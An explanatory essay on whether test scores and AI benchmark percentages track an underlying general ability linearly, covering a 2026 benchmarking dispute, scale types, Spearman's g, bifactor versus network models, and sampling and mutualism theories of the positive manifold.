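# Is there a "real intelligence" that test scores do not track linearly?

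## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied this pattern since the early twentieth century and still disagree about its cause. One explanation is that a single underlying ability drives performance on all the tests, and that scores measure it imperfectly. The same idea now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because models that score high on one set of questions tend to score high on others too. If such a "real intelligence" exists, test scores might rank people or models in the right order and yet exaggerate some gaps between them and shrink others.

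The 52 researchers who signed *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* in 1994 described intelligence as a very general capability and denied that it was merely "test-taking smarts". In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault take it as obvious that people and AI models have intelligence in different amounts, and they want one reliable test for both. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues were more cautious in *Intelligence* (1996), a report for the American Psychological Association. They recalled that two dozen prominent theorists had once tried to define intelligence and had produced two dozen different definitions. They also found no full agreement on what the general factor (g) means. This factor is a statistical summary of what all the tests in a battery share.

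### A dispute about benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually the fraction that a model gets right. People plot these scores over time and conclude from the curve that progress is speeding up or slowing down, or that scores will reach 80% by the end of the year. In a February 2026 blog post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob objected to this habit because the shape of a curve means something only if the score is proportional to what people want to measure. The usual way of assembling a benchmark does not ensure that. Whoever picks the tasks decides how many there are at each level of difficulty. If many tasks cluster at one level, a small improvement in a model produces a large jump in its score.

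Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a collection of 300 hard mathematics problems. Suppose a new model gains 20 percentage points, or 60 problems. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to require. The score is the same in both cases, so one has to look at the problems to tell which happened. Even which of two models is better at mathematics can depend on what one wants done. In a rough comparison based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Vaintrob imagined one system that solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, and another that solves 60% and 5%.

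Vaintrob acknowledges limits to the objection and accepts benchmarks for loose rankings and for checking whether a model can yet do a particular thing. Measures with their own units are also more acceptable to Vaintrob, such as how much faster people work with AI help, or the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model usually completes. Vaintrob claims no real background in benchmarking or statistics and does not know how distorted existing benchmarks are. The argument therefore shows that the distortion is possible and that few people check for it, but not that the distortion is large.

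The post also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, where a commenter defended the ordinary practice. The commenter called the percentage of correct answers a reasonably natural measure when people already regard the test as a meaningful assessment of human skill. Employers and schools use such tests, the commenter argued, and the tests sort people into jobs at least well enough to raise productivity. In the commenter's view, the best available quantitative statement is that a model does better than X percent of humans on some task that we care about. The commenter granted that one could argue for a higher-order "real intelligence" that does not track the percentage linearly. But the commenter said the percentage does track how fast models are approaching superhuman capability at the tested tasks, and that this should be the main concern as long as the tasks are useful.

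This position is sensible and has the advantage of needing no theory of intelligence, but it conflates the share of questions a person answers correctly with the share of people that person outscores. On a very hard exam, a candidate who answers 40% of the questions correctly may outscore nearly everyone.

Neither side believes in one true number for capability. Vaintrob also doubts that there is a correct way to rank a mind with strong logic and a poor memory against one with weak logic and a good memory, and the post uses "true capability" to mean whichever dimension somebody has chosen to care about. Both sides accept that scores can usually put models in order, but they disagree about whether scores can show how fast models are approaching a human level. Measuring that speed requires knowing the distances between models, and an ordering does not give those distances. Another commenter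 argued that if a trend line has been straight so far on a warped axis, it may still predict the next score well. That may be so, but the prediction would not show how much better a model with the higher score would be.

### Four separate questions

The remark about a "real intelligence" packs several claims into half a sentence, and each could be true or false without the others.

1. Is there one underlying ability behind success on many different tests, or only a statistical pattern?
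2. If there is one, do scores stand in a linear relation to it, so that equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in ability?
3. Does the idea carry over from humans to machines?
4. Does anyone need it in order to judge how close AI is to superhuman performance?

Someone could believe that humans have a general ability, meaning a single capacity that causes the general factor, but deny that language models have one. Someone else could believe that both have a general ability but that IQ points or benchmark percentages measure it badly. The commenter answers "no" to the fourth question and leaves the other three open.

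### Correlation and latent variables

The evidence on the first question consists mostly of correlations. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how well one set of scores predicts another when the scores come in pairs, such as the same pupils' scores on two tests. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, either score predicts the other perfectly. At 0, neither helps predict the other, and below 0, high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. The first release of the American Psychological Association report (Neisser 1995, *Intelligence*) put the correlation between IQ scores and school grades at about 0.50. Squaring that figure gives 0.25, so differences in IQ account for about a quarter of the variation in grades. Persistence, interest in school and willingness to study account for some of the rest.

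The parts of an intelligence test also correlate positively with one another. A person may be better with words than with shapes, but Neisser and colleagues explain that someone who scores high on one part is likely to be above average on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

Two quantities can be highly correlated without being linearly related, though. The numbers 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and 25), even though the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 9 while the gaps between the original numbers stay at 1. A test could therefore correlate almost perfectly with "real intelligence" and still misstate the size of the differences between people.

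Nobody observes intelligence directly, so researchers treat it as a latent variable, a quantity they infer from observed scores with a statistical model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) starts from the familiar thought that Einstein could not have come up with his famous equation without extraordinary intelligence. Here people infer his intelligence from the equation, which they can observe.

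Suppose pupils who get question 3 of an arithmetic test right also tend to get question 7 right. If one ability accounts for this link, then among pupils with exactly the same amount of that ability, a pupil's answer to question 3 should not help predict their answer to question 7. This condition is called local independence, and a latent variable model fits when the scores meet it.

A latent variable model can fit test scores well even if its variable isn't real, because many different mechanisms can produce the same scores. Borsboom and colleagues argue that using such models is hard to justify unless one takes the latent variable to be real. But they also argue that we can learn almost nothing from a model of differences *between* people about what goes on *inside* any one of them. Even if a general factor fit the scores perfectly, we still wouldn't know from that fit what, if anything,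 in a person's head corresponds to it.

### Percentiles, IQ and kinds of scale

A percentile is the share of a specified comparison group that scores below a given score. A runner who finishes ahead of 90 of the 100 people in a race is at the 90th percentile, whether the margin was a second or an hour. If the same runner enters an Olympic final and runs just as fast, the percentile may fall to zero.

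IQ scores come from much the same information, though they look more like a measurement. IQ was originally a quotient, mental age divided by actual age, but testers have since dropped that calculation. By convention, they now convert results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread, and about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. In the classic procedure, test makers rank the people in a reference sample and give each rank the score it would have on a bell curve. Someone who scores higher than 84% of the sample gets 115 because 84% of the curve lies below that score.

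| IQ score | Percentile (approximate) | Percentile points gained over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | – |
| 115 | 84 | 34 |
| 130 | 98 | 14 |
| 145 | 99.9 | 2 |

The steps in this table are equal in IQ points but shrink rapidly in percentiles. Both columns restate the same ranking, so neither can show which steps are equal in ability.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out the vocabulary for this problem in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. Someone who labels three cups of tea 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to hottest has an ordinal scale. The labels give only the order, so 1, 2 and 50 would serve just as well. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C convert to 50, 68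 and 86 °F, which are still equally spaced. The ratios change, though, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. This is why, as the encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* points out, it is a mistake to think that an object at 60 °C is twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The Kelvin scale begins at absolute zero and is a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" has a meaning. In kelvins, the hotter object is only about 10% above the cooler one.

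An ordinal scale remains valid under any change that keeps the order of its values, an interval scale only under changes of the form *x′ = ax + b* with *a* positive, and a ratio scale only under *x′ = ax*. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values is not even an interval scale.

The guarded verdict on intelligence tests was that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". Stevens did not want to forbid averaging such scores, since the averages often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The doubt persisted in a 1959 table, which appears in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. It lists raw test scores under "ordinal" and standard scores, which include IQ, under "interval" with a question mark.

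Benchmark scores that count solved problems form a ratio scale, since 60 solved problems is twice as many as 30. The same scores can mislead as a measure of mathematical ability, because they may only rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

### Two senses of "not linearly"

The phrase "do not track linearly" can refer to the relation between test scores and ability, or between ability and what people achieve with it in the world.

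An example from Borsboom and colleagues shows how a score can fail to rise in proportion to ability. John's intelligence is two standard deviations below the average, and he has a 70% chance of completing "2 + 2" correctly. His sister Jane is one standard deviation above the average and has a 99% chance. The three standard deviations between them raise the chance of a correct answer by 29 percentage points. Another three would raise it by one point at most, because the question is so easy that Jane is already almost certain to get it right. Psychologists represent this kind of nonlinear relationship with item response models, formulas that give the chance of a correct answer from the taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

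Practical results can also change out of proportion to ability. *General capability* (2026), an essay on measuring AI progress, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific discoveries. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, because nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on even a small share of its attempts would change the world, and a higher success rate would be a bonus.

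The two kinds of bend are hard to separate, because researchers can plot results against test scores but never against ability itself. Suppose that achievement equals the square of the test score. The data would be the same whether ability is proportional to the score and achievement grows as the square of ability, or ability is proportional to the square of the score and achievement is proportional to ability. *General capability* notes that the curved relation between IQ and most outcomes could mean either that the returns to being smarter accelerate or that IQ points understate the differences at the top.

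The commenter's concession that "real intelligence" might not track percentiles linearly was about the relationship between scores and ability. The defence that this hardly matters if the tasks are useful relies on the relationship between scores and results, which may also be nonlinear. A model that climbs from the 50th to the 60th percentile of programmers and one that climbs from the 89th to the 99th have both gained ten points, but an employer might pay very different sums for the two improvements.

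## How a general factor is computed from test scores

To compute a general factor, psychologists give the same people several tests, correlate each test with every other, and check whether one number per test can account for all the correlations. The method goes back to Charles Spearman (1904), who asked in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* whether the simple sensory tests then popular in laboratories were related to intelligence in everyday life.

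### Spearman's schoolchildren

One of Spearman's groups was the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. Each child came to his house and judged which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. Spearman made the differences smaller until the child got only about eight in ten answers right. To grade the children's intelligence, he collected three rankings. Their teacher ranked them for cleverness at school, and the two oldest children each ranked their schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school".

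All nine correlations between a sensory test and an intelligence ranking were positive, with an average of 0.38. Spearman suspected that crude measurement was hiding a much stronger relationship, since even the intelligence rankings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the sensory tests at only 0.25. To correct for this, he divided by the square root of the product of those two figures:

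0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.0

Spearman gave the result as 1.01 and, after checking it with a second formula, settled on 1. What the sensory tests had in common seemed to be the same as what the rankings had in common.

To test this reasoning, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target, both aiming at the same bands in the same order. Their hits correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and from these figures the formula corrected 0.52 to 1.00, which was right because their aims were identical. The correction works when the errors are independent, but 24 children are too few for a precise result. If the sensory tests had correlated at 0.35 instead of 0.25, a difference that chance could easily produce, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87.

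Spearman's best-known figures come from a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He tested 33 boys on pitch and kept the 22 who took music lessons, so that differences in practice would not distort the comparison. The school supplied examination results, which he adjusted for age, and a ranking in music.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
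| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and they follow a regular order. Classics has the highest correlation with each of the other measures, and French usually comes next. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and concluded that all intellectual activities share one fundamental "function (or group of functions)". By adding the words in brackets, he left open whether the shared element was a single thing.

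Spearman calculated these correlations from the boys' ranks instead of their marks because he thought ranks reduced chance error. The first general factor was therefore based only on the order of the pupils.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea amounts to a formula for each person's score on each test:

score = loading × g + specific part + error

The scores and g are on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is a fixed number for each test. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, in the encyclopedia entry *General Intelligence Factor*, explains it as the correlation the test would have with a hypothetical test that measured only g. The specific part covers whatever this test alone requires, such as knowledge of French irregular verbs. The error is luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep.

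The model assumes that g, the specific parts and the errors are uncorrelated. Two tests can then correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are *a* and *b*, the two standardised scores are *a*g + rest and *b*g + other rest. Their correlation is the average of their product across everyone tested. Every term in that product that contains a "rest" averages to zero, and the average of g² is 1, so the correlation is *ab*.

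Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations will be:

- tests 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- tests 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- tests 2 and 3: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers face the reverse problem, since they know the correlations and want the loadings. They can multiply the two correlations that involve test 1 and divide by the one that does not:

0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

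The loadings of tests 2 and 3 cancel, which leaves the square of the first loading, 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same steps give squares of 0.49 and 0.36 for tests 2 and 3. Each square is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, so g explains 64% of the differences between people on test 1 and 36% on test 3.

A person's g has to be estimated from a weighted sum of their scores. In this example the best weights are about 0.52, 0.32 and 0.22, with the largest weight on the test with the highest loading. Even if the model were exactly true, this estimate would correlate with g at only about 0.88, because three tests are too few to average out the specific parts and the errors.

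### The four-test check

With three tests, the model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so some set of loadings will usually reproduce the correlations exactly, even if the model is wrong. With four tests, it has only four loadings to fit six correlations, so a wrong model can fail to reproduce them.

Add a fourth test with a loading of 0.5. It correlates with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs. There are three ways to do this:

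- (1, 2) and (3, 4): 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- (1, 3) and (2, 4): 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- (1, 4) and (2, 3): 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each one multiplies all four loadings together. Spearman later made this comparison his standard check, and psychologists call the differences between the products tetrad differences. If one factor accounts for everything the tests share, these differences should be zero apart from chance. But if tests 3 and 4 were both vocabulary tests, they might correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first product would then rise to 0.28 while the others stayed at 0.168, and a single factor could not explain the result.

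The preparatory school's figures pass this check for some sets of four tests and do badly for others. For classics, French, English and music, the three products are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. For French, English, mathematics and pitch, they are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42. With so few boys, chance could account for gaps of that size. A test's calculated loading also depends on which other tests are used. The squared loading of classics is 0.97 when calculated with French and English, but an impossible 1.03 with mathematics and pitch.

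For this reason, modern programs fit all the loadings at once and choose the set that best reproduces the whole table. For Spearman's table, the loadings are 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. The product of any two loadings is within 0.06 of the correlation between those two measures, for all fifteen pairs. One factor summarises this table very well, though a good fit to a small sample is weak evidence about people in general.

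The blog post *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021) examines correlations among seven tests taken by 12,813 members of the US armed forces. If the one-factor model were exactly right, test scores would be uncorrelated among people with the same g, a property called local independence. Dynomight found that g accounted for most of what the tests shared, but the correlations remaining after accounting for g were mostly small rather than zero.

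### Group factors and a factor of factors

Spearman had already seen a trace of this leftover structure when he compared two Latin papers with two French papers. The corrected correlation between the languages was 0.86 instead of 1, because the Latin papers shared something that the French papers did not, and vice versa. Psychologists now call this a group factor, meaning one shared by a group of similar tests but not by the whole battery.

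The American psychologist Louis Thurstone built a method for finding group factors. Jensen lists the best established as reasoning, verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, number, spatial visualisation, perceptual speed and associative memory. Thurstone's early results seemed to eliminate g only because his method spread the variance shared by all the tests across the group factors, so no general factor could appear. When he looked for the factors that grouped the tests most clearly, he found that they correlated with one another. People with high verbal ability, for example, also tended to have high spatial ability.

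Correlations among factors also form a table, which can be factored in the same way. Suppose verbal, spatial and memory factors correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The arithmetic from the three-test example then gives them loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on what psychologists call a higher-order factor. The LessWrong commenter used "higher-order" for a possible "real intelligence", but in factor analysis it means only that a factor is computed from correlations among other factors. Such a factor is more abstract than a verbal factor and further from the actual scores, and the calculation does not make it more real.

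John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies organised human abilities into three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad group factors in the middle, and g at the top. Researchers later combined this scheme with work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's bottom layer as consisting of the individual subtests. The middle layer includes fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is largely acquired knowledge.

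In a layered model, g affects a subtest only through a group factor, so the subtest's loading on g is its loading on the group factor multiplied by that factor's loading on g. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9 on the verbal factor, and the verbal factor has a loading of 0.8 on g, then the test's loading on g is 0.72. This explains why, as Sarraf and colleagues discuss, the subtests with the highest g loadings tend to be tests of vocabulary and knowledge, even though fluid ability is the group factor closest to g and sometimes indistinguishable from it. Suppose the fluid factor has a loading of 1.0 on g, but a typical puzzle test has a loading of only 0.65 on the fluid factor. The puzzle test then has a g loading of 0.65, while a vocabulary test with loadings of 0.85 at both steps has a g loading of 0.72.

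### When g acts on each test directly

Some researchers prefer a bifactor model, in which g acts on every test directly and each group factor adds a contribution unrelated to g or to the other group factors. A vocabulary score then depends on g and on a verbal factor that contains only what verbal tests share beyond g.

One can rewrite any higher-order model in this form, but tests of the same group factor must then all have the same ratio of g loading to specific loading. In the example above, the verbal factor has a loading of 0.8 on g, so g accounts for 64% of its variance and the remaining 36% is purely verbal. The purely verbal part has a loading of 0.6, the square root of 0.36. A test with a loading of 0.9 on the verbal factor therefore has loadings of 0.72 on g and 0.54 on the purely verbal part, and a test with a loading of 0.7 has loadings of 0.56 and 0.42. The ratio is 4 to 3 in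 both cases. A bifactor model normally lets each test have its own ratio, so it can never fit the data worse than the higher-order model.

The bifactor model fits better than the higher-order model in more than 90% of published comparisons. *Why do bi-factor models outperform higher-order g factor models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines three possible explanations: the bifactor model may be true, the statistics researchers use to compare models may be biased in its favour, or the data may come from a network in which abilities influence one another directly and no g exists as a separate variable.

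To distinguish between these explanations, Kan and colleagues simulated data from known models. They took realistic values from the German version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test with 15 subtests. They used each of the three models (higher-order, bifactor and network) to generate 1,000 data sets of 1,425 simulated people. They then fitted all three models to all 3,000 data sets and used fit statistics to check which model fitted each one best.

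Statistics designed for choosing between models worked well when the true model was among the candidates. These statistics measure how closely a model matches the data, with a penalty for each extra number it has to estimate. When the higher-order model was true, the Bayesian information criterion selected it over the bifactor model every time, while the Akaike information criterion wrongly selected the bifactor model in 3.3% of cases. Kan and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that these statistics are biased. Researchers can still choose the wrong model if they use indices that only describe how closely each model matches the data. With the normed fit index, they would have chosen the bifactor model more than 99% of the time even though the higher-order model was true.

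Most importantly, the bifactor model still fit better than the higher-order model every time when a network had produced the scores. We should therefore expect the bifactor model to fit better both when it is true and when neither factor model is true. A true model should fail a test of exact fit only about 5% of the time, but the bifactor model failed it in all eight earlier analyses of real data from the Wechsler adult scales that Kan and colleagues tabulated. They think this makes the network explanation more plausible than the bifactor one.

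That conclusion counts against the bifactor models researchers have tried, but it does not rule out factor models in general. A higher-order or bifactor model with a few extra links between tests might fit the real data just as well as a network. Kan and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that researchers can never determine what produced the scores from statistical analysis alone.

### How large the factor is and whether it depends on the tests

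In human data, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people on the tests in a battery. The rest comes from group factors, specific abilities and error. The figure depends on both who takes the tests and which tests they take. Dynomight points out that with physical tests, adding a few 80-year-olds to a group of 20-year-olds would sharply raise all the correlations, because the older people would do worse at everything.

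If every battery of tests produced a different g, the factor would reflect the choice of tests more than differences between people. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) compared the g factors from three batteries, using 436 adults who were mostly twins raised apart and those twins' relatives and spouses. They took 42 tests over a week of assessments. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and patterns, and the third was the original Wechsler adult scale. The researchers computed a higher-order g for each battery, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

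This is stronger evidence than earlier studies had provided. Some of those applied different methods of factor analysis to a single set of tests and found that the resulting g scores correlated at 0.93 or more. Johnson and colleagues point out that a theorem from 1938 makes such agreement almost inevitable. If many tests all correlate positively, any two positively weighted sums of them will be nearly identical. Agreement between batteries of different tasks doesn't follow from the theorem in the same way. Still, 0.99 is a correlation between latent variables, from which the model has removed error and everything specific to a test. People's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely.

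In the same data, the g loadings of the 42 tests ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. The average squared loading is about 0.38, so g explained about 38% of the variation on a typical test. Johnson and colleagues warn against treating the rest as noise, because parts of it also correlated between batteries.

A follow-up study, *Still just 1 g* (2008), tested 500 Dutch seamen on five batteries that contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between the batteries' g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, and the lowest was 0.77. A battery needs varied tasks because a general factor computed from a few similar ones also reflects whatever is specific to that kind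 of task.

School achievement tests also have a general factor. Kaufman et al. (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between this factor and the g from cognitive tests. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 and generally rose with age. General ability in school subjects therefore overlaps heavily with general ability on intelligence tests, but the two are not quite the same.

### What the computation cannot establish

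g is a robust summary of test scores because different broad batteries produce similar values of it. A person's g from one battery can be used to predict roughly how that person will do on another, even if the tasks look quite different. This agreement does not show that a general ability causes the scores, because g is computed only from correlations. As early as 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected that the same pattern of correlations could arise without any general ability.

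Dynomight found that tests of physical fitness have a positive manifold too. Among college students in Michigan, for example, those with a stronger grip tended to run a faster 75-yard dash. One could compute a general factor of fitness from such results and use it to make predictions, but few people would conclude that the body contains a single quantity that makes someone good at running, balancing and throwing.

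The calculation also does not show whether scores rise in proportion to ability. The formula multiplies g by a fixed loading, so it assumes that an equal step in g adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale. High correlations do not confirm that assumption. The unit of g is the standard deviation of the people who took the tests. If every battery compressed the differences among the most able people, every g would too, and the batteries could still agree almost perfectly.

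## What could produce the general factor

A general factor appears whenever all the tests in a battery correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that the factor follows algebraically from these correlations, so the correlations are what need explaining. One explanation is that a single cause affects performance on every test. Three others need no such cause: different tests may draw on some of the same small processes, separate abilities may help one another grow during childhood, or a few attentional processes may limit performance on many kinds of task.

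All four explanations accept the general factor, but they disagree about general ability. If John does well on both a vocabulary test and a test of mentally rotating shapes, the positive manifold does not show that he used the same ability for both. The general factor describes differences between people, so, as Kovacs and Conway put it, the last survivor of a meteor strike would still be able to think but would have no g. Even Arthur Jensen, one of the strongest defenders of g, held that it was not a mental process. He wrote that one could discover a process by watching a single person, but a factor only by comparing several.

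### One cause behind every test

Spearman proposed that all intellectual work draws on a supply of mental energy, and that people with more of it would do better at all of that work. Later researchers looked for something they could measure. Jensen proposed the speed of mental operations, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed how efficiently nerve cells pass on signals. Others have suggested brain size, the brain's capacity to rewire itself, or working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it.

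Most of these candidates would affect every ability without being abilities in the ordinary sense, much as a computer's clock speed affects how well every program runs. This version of the theory is compatible with people using quite different skills for vocabulary and mental rotation, as long as something in the brain makes all those skills better or worse together.

One argument for a common cause is its simplicity, since one number per person accounts for most of what a varied set of tests has in common. A common cause also fits the finding that tests with more complex tasks tend to have higher g loadings, whatever their content. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards. It also fits the finding that g helps predict performance at school and work. In a 2016 reply to Kovacs and Conway, the sociologist Linda Gottfredson writes that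 when researchers make these predictions using broad test batteries, g accounts for most of the predictive power and the narrower abilities add little.

The main objection is that nobody has found the cause. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that speed, working memory and various properties of the brain play a major part in intelligence, but note that researchers do not generally accept any of them as the single source of g. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, looked promising in a 2012 study, but it explained only about 10% of the variance in g. Almost any simple mental task correlates with IQ, but the correlation stays below 0.30, a limit psychologists call the "0.30 barrier", so each task accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in IQ.

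The psychologist Douglas Detterman noticed that these simple tasks correlate with g but hardly at all with one another, and that they explain much of g only in combination. If they all measured one underlying cause, even badly, they should correlate with one another at least a little. The pattern makes more sense if g combines several independent things.

Working memory correlates with fluid ability much more strongly than the simple tasks do, at 0.72 and 0.85 in two meta-analyses. But tests of working memory also all correlate positively with one another, and they appear to draw on several processes. Explaining g by working memory therefore leaves much the same puzzle of why different tests correlate.

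Some brain injuries damage a person's verbal abilities and spare the spatial ones, while others do the reverse. This could not happen if people used a single general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation. Defenders of g can answer that such injuries affect only the narrower abilities below g. Kovacs and Conway find this hard to accept because damage to the frontal lobes severely impairs fluid reasoning, the ability closest to g, but often leaves acquired knowledge untouched.

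This evidence counts more against a single ability that people use in every task than against a shared property such as the efficiency of nerve cells. Such a property might consist of thousands of small biological differences, which would explain why no single measurement captures much of it. But a common cause with thousands of separate parts is hard to distinguish from the next explanation.

### Many small processes that tests share

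In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman that every test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated processes, which he called bonds. In his account, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Imagine 100 processes that vary from person to person. How well one of them works is unrelated to how well any other works. One test uses a random 50 of the processes, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 50 work. A second test uses another random 50. On average, the two tests share 25 processes.

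If each process has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 50. Only the shared processes make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is 25. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

This correlation is substantial, and no general ability produced it. With ten such tests, a given process has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking part in all of them, so probably no process would be common to every test.

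The same reasoning works for tests that use different shares of the processes. If one test uses a fraction *p* and another a fraction *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*. The one-factor model gives the same formula, with √*p* and √*q* as the loadings. Three tests that use 64%, 49% and 36% of the processes would have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the same correlations as in the earlier example, where a single g produced them. Spearman's four-test check cannot distinguish the two explanations, because tests that sample processes at random also pass it.

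Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's theory in 2009. Kovacs and Conway quote their conclusion that there is "no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" models. A common cause is therefore sufficient but not necessary to explain the positive manifold.

In Thomson's model, a person with a high g is someone whose 100 processes add up to a high total, because a test's loading on g, √*p*, is also its correlation with that total. Any large and varied battery would estimate the same total. Sampling theory would therefore also predict the near-perfect agreement that Johnson and colleagues found between the g factors of three batteries, so this agreement cannot settle whether g is a single cause.

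Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to the theory from Jensen and Eysenck. If loadings depend on how many processes a test uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Similar tests should share more processes than dissimilar ones and so correlate more highly, yet repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tests of visual search and memory search correlate highly even though they look unrelated. Finally, if every task draws on processes from all over the brain, an injury should weaken everything a little, but some injuries cause very specific losses.

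Kovacs and Conway answer all three objections by giving up the idea that tests sample processes at random. They think the processes that control attention matter most. A narrow test can have a high loading if it depends heavily on those processes. Repeating digits backwards requires them and repeating digits forwards mostly does not, which explains the modest correlation between the two. Visual search and memory search both depend on them. The effect of an injury depends more on whether it damages the regions that control attention than on how much tissue is lost.

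These replies defend the general idea of sampling, but not Thomson's version. His version also has trouble explaining group factors, since purely random samples give no reason for verbal tests to correlate more with one another than with spatial tests. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, add that nobody specified what the bonds were. Without a psychological account of the bonds, the theory shows how a general factor could arise but does not predict which tests will correlate most.

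### Abilities that help one another grow

Separate abilities might also become correlated because each makes the others easier to develop. A child who remembers more can learn better strategies, and better strategies help the child remember more. Language and reasoning also help each other. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, a term from biology for relationships that benefit both sides.

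They compare the mind to a lake. Suppose that lakes with clear water also tend to have more kinds of fish and plants. One could compute a general factor of lake quality from these measurements, but there would not have to be a single substance that made some lakes good, because the fish, plants and water affect one another.

Their model borrows an equation that biologists use for populations of species. It describes how fast each ability grows:

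dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and aᵢ sets how quickly it grows. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, set, for instance, by the size of the brain systems it relies on. Mᵢⱼ weights how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term on the right produces fast growth that levels off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from the other abilities.

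Growth stops when the right-hand side equals zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ, multiplying by Kᵢ and rearranging gives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. If **x** and **K** are the lists of final levels and limits, **M** is the table of weights and **I** is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1, the solution for all the abilities at once is:

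**x** = (**I** − **M**)⁻¹**K**

The starting levels and growth rates have disappeared, so in this model they do not affect where a person ends up.

Take just two abilities, memory and reasoning, that help each other with a weight of 0.3. Their final levels are:

- memory: x₁ = (K₁ + 0.3K₂) / 0.91
- reasoning: x₂ = (K₂ + 0.3K₁) / 0.91

Someone with a limit of 10 for both memory and reasoning reaches about 14.3 in each. A second person with the same reasoning limit but a memory limit of 12 reaches about 16.5 in memory and 14.9 in reasoning, because better memory also raises reasoning.

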